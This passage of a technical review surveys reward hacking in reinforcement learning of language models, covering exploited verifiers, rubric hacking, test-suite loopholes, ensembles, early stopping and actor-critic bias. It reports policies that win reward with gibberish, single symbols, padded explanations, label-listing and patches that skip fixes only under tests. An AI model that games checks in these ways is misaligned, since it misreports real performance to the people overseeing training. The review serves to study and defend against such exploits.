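A hybrid reward recovered some of the correct answers that the rule missed. It applied the rule first, then used a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck only the answers that the rule rejected. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on each reward. The policy averaged 57.3% across six mathematics benchmarks with the hybrid and 55.0% with the rule alone, but training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer.

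Next, they fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. On the answers that the rule rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 training iterations with this verifier in the hybrid, the policy's reward jumped while GPT-4o's grades for the same answers fell. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or long gibberish instead of an answer. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely better than with the rule alone, and training then collapsed.

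| Verifier | Precision | Recall | AIME 2024 | Six benchmarks | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | over 0.99 | about 0.86 | 15.3 | 55.0 | no |
| Rule, then untuned model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 20.4 | 57.3 | no |
| Rule, then fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 17.8 | 55.6 | yes |
| Discriminative verifier | 0.90 | 0.78 | 21.7 | – | no |

The precision and recall of the three learned verifiers cover only answers that the rule rejected, so they aren't comparable with the rule's.

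The discriminative verifier, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without writing reasoning. Throughout training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that a generative verifier is easier to exploit because text in the answer can influence the reasoning the verifier writes before its verdict. They also tested each verifier on 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers. Across the six kinds they highlight, the fine-tuned generative verifier accepted between 10.6% and 35.0% of the answers, and xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1%.

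Fine-tuning can't be the whole cause of the weakness, because xVerify is also fine-tuned. Size is also an unlikely cause, because a version of xVerify with only 0.5 billion parameters resisted the same attacks. But the verifiers also differed in their training data, and the result in training comes from one run. The gain in accuracy may also be small. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which xVerify improved on a rule-based checker by only 0.8 points when used as a reward.

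Accuracy on a static test did not predict which verifier would resist exploitation, because the test contained few of the strange outputs that the policy later learned to write. Testing with attacks predicts this better, but still imperfectly. The untuned model accepted 23.6% of empty symbols, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues think their policy was too weak to find the error, so a stronger one might find it.

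The hybrid design offers little protection against this kind of exploit. The model cannot reject an answer that the rule accepts, but every answer that the rule rejects, including gibberish, still goes to the model.

### Which errors a policy finds

Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies helps explain why policies exploit some errors and miss others. An error's trigger has to appear in the policy's outputs by chance often enough for training to reinforce it, and it has to raise the reward reliably. In one arithmetic experiment they describe, researchers planted errors in an accurate checker. When the checker accepted every answer containing a certain keyword, the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the accurate checker. When the trigger was a common opening word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

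Hand-written checks can have exploitable errors too, but language-model judges are open to a particularly wide range of inputs. Gupta and Joshi report the average rates at which judges accepted single symbols or generic opening phrases in place of answers:

| Judge | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

These models all date from 2024, and newer judges may handle such inputs better. Policies learn to exploit these errors during training. In one run, a single stock phrase made up 94% of the policy's outputs. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

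Developers can fine-tune a judge to reject known triggers. In one study, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. A new search then found other triggers, which the improved judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

A verifier's error rate can also change as the policy improves. One verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. This test did not involve reinforcement learning, but a policy that improves during training could cause the same shift.

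A judge's static accuracy is still a rough guide to whether it will improve the policy. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

On open-ended tasks, exploits are usually harder to recognise than gibberish. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length as examples. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of eight biases planted in a judge, after 68 to 478 training steps. Policies took longer to exploit biases less related to the task.

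### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

A rubric is a checklist for judging the answer to a particular prompt. It is like the checklists of Dash and colleagues, except that some criteria can count for more than others. The policy can score well without answering well because the verifier marks criteria as met when they aren't, or because the rubric leaves out something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three much stronger models graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's grades and the training verifier's came from the verifier's verdicts, not the rubric.

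Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training verifier's newly accepted criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The rise may be partly arithmetic, because when a policy runs out of real improvements, mistaken acceptances become a larger share of new acceptances even if their number stays constant. Better evidence of harm comes from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

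The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

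The strong verifier did not solve the problem of missing criteria. The panel models preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of prompts when they compared medical answers using the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

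The rubrics' design is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. As training continued, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. They also trained each combination only once, and their panel could miss the same problems as the verifiers.

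*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on one template that satisfies every criterion. This could make existing criteria harder to exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

### Telling excellent outputs from good ones

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward errors do the most harm when they affect the best outputs, because a strongly optimised policy produces little else. If the reward ranks outputs evenly from 0 to 1, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights an output of rank u in proportion to e^(u/β). At β = 0.1, the top tenth of outputs gets 63% of the probability and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

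Their formula also gives the policy's win rate, the chance that its output beats a random one from the reference policy. At β = 0.02, a perfect reward gives a win rate of 98%. A reward that ranks the top tenth of outputs correctly but the rest in reverse order still gives 97%, while one that reverses only the top tenth gives 92%.

The theory assumes that outputs of equal quality always get equal scores, so it can't describe a reward model that correctly rejects most bad outputs but gives a high score to one meaningless symbol. Accuracy among the best outputs therefore isn't enough to prevent the exploits that Huang and colleagues saw.

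To make the reward more accurate among the best answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare two strong answers to a prompt and add rubric criteria that distinguished them. For one medical prompt, the new criterion required mentioning urgent imaging. Repeating this with varied answers from several strong models raised the trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B from 21.7% to 34.4% on health questions and from 37.2% to 49.6% on finance questions. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which could have inflated these gains, but scores on HealthBench also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

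The refined rubrics delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Performance began to fall only late in training, whereas with the original rubrics it peaked early and then dropped quickly. The refined rubrics were also still poor at separating strong answers, agreeing with GPT-4.1's preferences on 47.9% of pairs of such answers, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors. A version made from less varied answers reached 49.2% but trained a slightly worse policy, which is another sign that accuracy on fixed pairs does not reliably predict how well a policy will perform after training.

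### Combining several reward models

Combining BLEURT with another metric stopped the collapse onto hotel reviews. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested combinations of reward models in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

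In best-of-n sampling, using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or penalising disagreement among them, led to no overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaging the scores failed with the noisy labels because one very high score can still raise the average. PPO still exploited the ensembles somewhat without a small KL penalty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They trained 25 reward models per task from five pretraining runs. The models were about equally accurate on data like their training data, yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning.

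Some exploits received high rewards from every model in the ensemble. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. Coste and colleagues' experiment could reveal such exploits less easily because its gold model both supplied the labels and defined the true reward, so the labels contained random errors at most. Human labels can contain a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses, and every reward model trained on them can learn it.

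Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how shared errors limit an ensemble. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has a variance of

σ² ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ).

When ρ is 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². Real judges can be highly correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

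Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, their scores are the same as if the answer were one point better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality, such as an exact check or human ratings. Afrin and Shihab also prove an upper bound on how far such errors can raise the selected answer's score above its true quality. The bound grows with √(log K), where K is the number of candidates searched, so it doubles between 10 candidates and 10,000.

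### Stopping before quality falls

Since the true reward usually rises before it falls, a developer can keep most of the gain by stopping training in time. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The policy stopped moving away from the initial policy sooner, but its gold score at any given distance was no higher. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues found that preventing overoptimisation with a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, which clearly reduced performance, while a penalty of 0.01 was enough with their conservative ensembles and barely reduced performance.

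Choosing when to stop training is difficult because the proxy reward does not show when the policy's outputs stop improving. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak verifier, the proxy reward was at or near its highest point at the end of training, long after the panel's grades had stopped improving. Grading every checkpoint with a panel of strong models would show when the grades peak, but it is expensive.

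Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that is easier to compute, the *self-internalization gap*. They show the rubric to the policy, sample ten answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, and in all four main runs its best point came within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's grades.

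This signal can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With the strong verifier, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the panel models preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric. Stopping early also limits how much the policy can gain, so a developer who wants further improvement has to repair the reward, for example by retraining it on the policy's new outputs.

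## Are fixed metrics safer from exploitation?

Fixed metrics are safer when they check everything that matters about a task, but most check only part of it. A policy can exploit whatever the metric leaves unchecked, just as it can exploit the errors of a learned reward model.

The case for fixed metrics is strongest where a program can check exactly whether an answer is correct. A string comparison gives no credit for flattery, length or a confident tone, and a proof checker such as Lean rejects any argument with an invalid step. Under an exact check, the policy can score better only by getting more answers right. Rule-based mathematics checkers are nearly exact in what they accept, since over 99% of the answers they accepted in Huang and colleagues' tests were correct. But these checkers check only the final answer, and a test suite runs a program on only some of its possible inputs. If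 the developer also wants sound reasoning, or code that works on other inputs, the check is only a proxy for what they want.

### A task where the true reward is known

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measures the effect of training a policy on such proxies, on a task whose true reward a program can calculate. The policy explains the decisions of a gate, a program that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. Each gate applies an ordered list of rules to ten features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

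A good explanation names the features that caused the decision and no others. A set of features is *sufficient* if their values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, and *minimal* if removing any feature would break that guarantee. Suppose a gate's only rule blocks interns from emailing credentials. The minimal sufficient reason for blocking an intern's attempt is the role, the tool and the credentials.

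The exact reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

It also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites the three features above and three irrelevant ones has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.67.

The researchers then damaged this reward in seven ways. An outcome-only check tests only for the right decision word. A sufficiency check tests whether the cited features guarantee the decision, and a recall-only check tests whether they include a minimal reason. These two give the padded explanation above full marks. The other four versions misread features at random, confuse related features, use an outdated gate with a rule missing, or have a language model identify the cited features.

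For each reward, the researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps, then scored it exactly on 96 cases from gates it had not seen in training. Training on the exact reward raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Training on the sufficiency check produced a reported score of 0.940, but the true score fell to 0.667, and to 0.639 in a second run.

The policy had learned to pad its explanations with features that didn't matter. One late example cited eight features, only three of which mattered, and received a perfect score on the sufficiency check. The explanations became slightly shorter as they cited more features, so a developer watching for longer outputs would have missed the exploit.

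The outcome-only check failed differently, by giving no learning signal on 137 of the 150 steps. The policy almost always stated the right decision, so all eight explanations in a group usually earned the same score. The true score ended at 0.714. The check did nothing to improve the explanations, but the policy didn't exploit it either, because there was no reward left to gain.

Training with the language model ended at 0.865, about level with the exact reward. This shows that a learned component can be harmless in a task where a hand-written check is badly exploited. However, this was a single run, and the language model only identified which features an explanation cited before a formula calculated the score, so the result doesn't show that language-model judges are safe in general.

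### Why overgenerous checks are the dangerous ones

Before training, the researchers measured each reward's *selection error*, the chance that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations. Ties count as half an error, so a reward that can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones has a selection error of 0.5. The measurement uses prepared explanations with known true scores, so it doesn't require a policy.

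| Training reward | Selection error | Average error in score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language model reads the features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Outdated gate | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Related features confused | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% of features misread | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| 15% of features misread | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
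| 30% of features misread | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |

(Two scores are from two runs.)

Selection error matters because training compares outputs within a group, so a reward that scores every explanation 0.3 too low does no harm. The outdated gate's error was nearly uniform in this way. In one run, it gave a score of 0.619 at the end of training, when the true score was 0.875.

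The direction of the errors also matters. Misreading 30% of the features produced a much higher selection error than the sufficiency check did, but about the same loss in true score. A reward that is too generous can teach the policy to repeat a particular bad behavior, while one that is too strict fails to reward good outputs, which mostly wastes training.

The researchers summarise this as

loss in true score ≈ β · s · u,

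where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which the scores within a group differed. The fitted β was 1.81 for overgenerous rewards and 0.77 for overly strict ones. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives a loss of 0.21, close to the actual 0.20. But the researchers fitted the formula to these same runs, so this agreement is weak evidence.

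A second implementation, with another family of models added, provides a better test. The sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. Overgenerous rewards again did more damage for the same selection error. However, the damage was smaller than in the original experiment (0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218), and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also trained no model with more than 4 billion parameters. Selection error is therefore a promising way to rank rewards by risk, but it can't yet predict how much quality a policy will lose.

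### When wrongly accepted answers take over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a theory of how exploitation grows under any frozen verifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts, whether hand-written or learned. The theory assumes the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. A policy's outputs then fall into three groups: correct answers (G), wrongly accepted answers (H) and rejected answers (N). The reward depends only on how often the verifier accepts an answer, so it can't favour G over H.

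Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. For each group, s is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. The balance between wrongly accepted and correct answers then changes at the rate

d/dt log(p_H / p_G) = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

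The part with two differences is *leakage*. It is positive when the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also make wrongly accepted answers more likely than correct ones. When it is negative, learning the task counteracts the exploit. The part containing q is *hack bias*, which is never negative and grows as wrong answers make up more of what the verifier accepts. That share rises whenever the two parts add up to more than zero, so exploitation can reinforce itself.

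In the simplest case, where the policy has a separate parameter for each answer, this reduces to the familiar effect that, among equally rewarded answers, the policy drifts towards those that are already more common.

In a simulation, whether training improved correctness depended on what share of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, correctness improved. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout, although the reward kept rising.

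The researchers also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The result shows how far exploitation can go but doesn't measure how often it happens, because the researchers deliberately started with a model that gave as many wrongly accepted answers as correct ones.

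### Why training records can't reveal the errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that training records alone can't reveal whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers, even if they include every output, verdict and update. Suppose two training runs have the same prompts, policy and verifier, but every accepted answer is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the verdicts, so both runs produce the same records, and any test of those records that flags the second run must also flag the first.

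Knowing that errors exist doesn't reveal which accepted answers are wrong. A KL penalty uses only the policy and the verifier, so it can't guarantee fewer errors without also reducing correct answers. The proof doesn't rule out a monitor with other knowledge of the task, such as a person who can read the answers and recognise a mistake.

Audits supply the missing information by checking whether some accepted answers are correct. The paper's method uses the errors they find to compute an update that makes those errors less likely. It then removes the part of the update that would change how fast acceptance is rising. This protects the acceptance rate, so probability taken from wrongly accepted answers goes to correct ones.

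On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised final correctness from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The formal guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the errors. Partial audits can still work if the errors are similar enough that discouraging the audited ones also discourages the rest.

### Errors that repeat across prompts

In theory, a KL penalty stops a policy from favouring wrongly accepted answers, because the best policy keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows why actual training departs from this. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding or rejecting an answer on one prompt also changes its probability on others.

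Their task was single-digit multiplication, with 64 problems and a very small transformer. The verifier accepted the right product and one wrong number for each problem. The researchers kept the number of errors constant but changed how many problems shared the same wrong number.

When each problem had its own accepted wrong number, the average share of wrong answers among those accepted fell from about 13% to 2.5%. Each wrong number was rejected on the other 63 problems, which made the policy less likely to give it on any problem. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong number, the share ended at 16%, and accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. There was almost no difference between the two cases when the policy had separate parameters for each problem.

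The increase to 16% could be due to chance, and the result depends on the learning rate. At three times that learning rate, the shared wrong number spread in all ten runs. The reliable finding is that exploitation increases with the number of prompts on which the same trick works. This could explain why a symbol such as "{", which a learned verifier may accept for many different problems, is so dangerous. Li and colleagues propose this pattern as a reason earlier studies of faulty verifiers disagree.

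It also affects which errors are worth fixing. In the multiplication task, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

### Incomplete test suites

Weak unit tests usually make a different error on each task, so this theory predicts limited damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of weak tests on 250 short Python tasks. One set of models trained on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The models, tasks and training time were the same.

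Training on the weak original tests inflated the reward but did the models little harm. These models earned 8.4 points more reward during training. On new tasks, scored with the larger suites, they did 0.20 points worse, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap.

The inflation was concentrated in tasks with poor tests. On those tasks, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on other tasks. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failures from the main model and found that about half the programs were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not grow. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded existing errors but did not cause the models to learn new ones.

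These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps on short problems. A stronger model may find more to exploit. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write bad patches for 49 real software repair tasks. On 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8% with the same tests, so a test suite's measured safety depends partly on the model used to attack it.

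Different behaviour isn't always wrong, since a task may allow several valid solutions. On 21.8% of tasks, the newer model's patches behaved differently on inputs described in the task. Some patches were clearly exploits, including one that skipped the fix only when particular tests were running. Rajan took a sample of 873 patches from the data used to train an open coding agent and had a language model review those that differed from the correct fix. It classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes that had passed their tests.

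Adding tests can help, but 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote also rejected the correct fix. Developers therefore need to run each new test on a correct solution, or they may replace false positives with false negatives.

Exploitation can spread quickly when one trick defeats the check on every task. In *Steering RL Training*, a coding environment let the policy interfere with its own tests, and the share of answers exploiting this rose from 0.09% to about 79%. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, related Qwen 3 models trained with 26 kinds of flawed checker learned to exploit them much more slowly. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that the limited tests didn't catch. The difference fits the idea that errors shared across tasks matter most, although the experiments differed in other ways.

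### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit in reasoning tasks that have an exact logical checker. Each task describes some trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker runs the rule on the trains and compares the results with the labels.

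A model can pass by listing every eastbound train by name. The checker checks the labels correctly but doesn't test whether the answer is a general rule. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and ran the same answer again. A general rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails.

On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano produced 368 shortcuts, meaning answers that passed the original check but failed the renamed one, while GPT-5 produced four. For GPT-5 mini, the number rose from 0 to 32 to more than 80 as reasoning effort increased. Across all models, most shortcuts came on harder tasks.

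Helff and colleagues say that only models trained with RLVR use the shortcuts. None of the other models they tested used them, but neither did two of the three Olmo models, which were also trained with RLVR. The training methods of the OpenAI models are also only presumed.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on these tasks, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward began to exceed the score under renaming after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run with each checker, but the experiment shows that a policy can learn to exploit a deterministic program and that another deterministic program can remove the incentive.

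### What predicts exploitation better

Knowing whether a reward is learned helps less in predicting exploitation than knowing which outputs it wrongly rewards and how easily the policy can produce them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of errors to an exact arithmetic checker. Random errors, or consistent rejections of some correct answers, mostly just delayed learning. Consistently accepting some wrong answers could stop progress early or destroy the policy's ability to do the task.

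Some trigger words only stalled training while others ruined it, because the damage depended on whether the exploit interfered with the task. The policy could add "Certainly" to mostly correct arithmetic, but "python" led it to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary result.

In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting them on only one side of the right answer halved the range of accepted errors, but the results were worse because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

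Occasional exact checks helped most when the exploit was compatible with the task. Egashira and colleagues largely prevented the stalls by using the exact checker once every ten steps, but they had to use it every other step to prevent collapses caused by the exploit.

Developers can look for some of these errors before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing verifiers with many unusual outputs, a common way to find software bugs. Zhang's check takes less work, using only 16 programs per task from the untrained model, each scored with both the weak and the strong tests. It predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80), but not how much the model's ability would suffer.

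A learned reward can also cover something that a program misses. For instructions with checkable requirements, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier methods that add either a reward model trained on preferences or a language model that checks whether the response does what the user intended. Both require more computation, and the learned part introduces its own errors.

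Fixed metrics still have one practical advantage, because their errors are often easier to repair once found. Helff and colleagues closed the train loophole by renaming the trains, whereas judges fine-tuned to reject known triggers still accepted new ones.

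## How does a learned reward differ from the critic in actor-critic training?

A reward model defines the goal of training, while a critic predicts how much reward the current policy will collect from a given point. The critic learns by comparing its predictions with the rewards the policy then receives. Both are learned estimates that steer the policy, and both are often networks that read text and output a number. In RLHF with PPO, the reward model scores the finished output, and the critic estimates after each token what that score will be.

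Suppose a policy solves a problem 30% of the time and a correct answer earns 1. The critic should predict 0.3 given the problem. If training raises the success rate to 80%, the right prediction becomes 0.8, although a correct answer still earns 1. If the critic still predicts 0.3, the next batch of rewards will push its prediction up. The rewards can't correct a frozen reward model that gives 1 to a wrong answer, because they are that model's own scores.

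### A bad baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

The safest use of a critic is as a baseline, b, which the training program subtracts from the observed reward. The baseline may depend on the state s (the prompt and the tokens so far) but not on the action a (the next token). In any given state, it contributes this to the expected gradient:

E[ b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) ] = b(s) Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

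The middle step uses ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and the last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1. Shen and colleagues use the same identity to show that training can ignore rewards that came before an action when scoring that action.

Take two equally likely actions worth 1 and 0, with one adjustable number, or logit, for each. Raising the first logit changes the log-probability of the first action at a rate of 0.5 and that of the second at −0.5. The expected gradient on the first logit is

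0.5 · 0.5 · (1 − b) + 0.5 · (−0.5) · (0 − b) = 0.25(1 − b) + 0.25b = 0.25.

The baseline cancels, but it still affects the noise in each sample:

| Baseline | Estimate from sampling the first action | Estimate from sampling the second action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (accurate) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 (far too high) | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

The accurate baseline removes all the noise in this example. The bad one makes a single sample almost useless, but the average over many samples is still right.

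An error in an action's score does not cancel out of the expected gradient. If a reward model mistakenly gives the second action 1.2 instead of 0, the expected gradient becomes 0.25 · 1 − 0.25 · 1.2 = −0.05, and training favours the worse action.

The proof also holds when the baseline uses information that the policy never sees, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the action. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave their critics the reference answer to each maths problem, which makes the policy's chance of success easier to predict.

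### Bootstrapping brings the bias back

Many methods also use the critic to estimate what an action is worth, a practice called *bootstrapping*. Instead of waiting for the final reward, they compare the critic's predictions before and after the action:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is any reward received at that step and V is the critic's prediction. V(sₜ) is a baseline and does no harm. V(sₜ₊₁) depends on the action, so the proof doesn't cover it. If the critic predicts 1.2 for the state that follows the second action, this estimate produces the same gradient of −0.05 as the faulty reward model. It is unbiased only when the critic is exact.

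PPO usually blends short and long estimates through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which without discounting is

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed reward minus the baseline. A lower λ reduces noise but relies more on the critic. In the two-action example, with the final reward arriving one step later, a λ of 0.95 gives the false prediction a weight of only 0.05, and the gradient is 0.235. The same λ works less well for long outputs. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VAPO* that 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, so a token 100 places from the end receives almost none of the final reward directly.

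The critic's error usually doesn't last, because the policy receives a reward of 0 each time it tries the second action. If the critic moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each observed reward, two tries lower the prediction from 1.2 to 0.97, and the one-step estimate favours the first action again. A frozen reward model would keep scoring the second action 1.2.

### When the policy climbs the critic

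In robotics, an action is often a set of continuous values, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Deterministic policy gradient methods train a critic Q(s, a) to estimate the long-run reward of taking action a in state s. They differentiate the critic to find which small change in the action would raise its estimate, then adjust the policy to make that change. The critic takes the place of the reward in the policy's update, so the policy drifts towards actions whose value the critic overestimates.

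Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that this causes overestimation. They compare a policy updated with the critic, π_c, and a policy updated with the true values, π_t. If the steps are small enough, the critic rates π_c at least as highly as π_t, while π_t is truly at least as good as π_c. Assume the critic doesn't underrate π_t on average. Then

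critic's value of π_c ≥ critic's value of π_t ≥ true value of π_t ≥ true value of π_c,

so the critic rates its own favourite at or above its true value.

They also measured the effect in two simulated walking tasks, using DDPG, a standard method. Over a million training steps, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the rewards the policy actually collected in 1,000 episodes. The critic clearly overestimated in both tasks. Bootstrapping can make this worse, because an overestimate for one state enters the training target for the states before it. The policy may then repeat a bad action because the critic overestimates its value.

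Their remedy is to train two critics and build the training target from the lower estimate:

y = r + γ · min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) ),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose an action is worth 0 and each critic is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The lower estimate averages −0.5, so this method tends to underestimate. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer that error because the policy avoids underrated actions, so the error spreads less. Their full algorithm, TD3, beat earlier methods on all seven tasks they tried, although it also includes delayed policy updates and other changes. Later work, such as *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021), tries to correct the underestimates.

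Coste and colleagues took the lowest score from several reward models, which works on the same principle and is just as vulnerable to shared errors. Fujimoto and colleagues note that their two critics aren't fully independent, since they learn from the same stored experience and the same targets. But new rewards can still correct both critics, whereas an ensemble of frozen reward models isn't corrected as the policy trains.

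That correction requires the policy to try the overrated action. Offline reinforcement learning trains only on a fixed record of past experience. If the policy comes to prefer an action that isn't in the record, there is no observed reward to correct the critic's estimate of it, so the critic is as exploitable as a frozen reward model.

### Generative adversarial networks as actor-critic training

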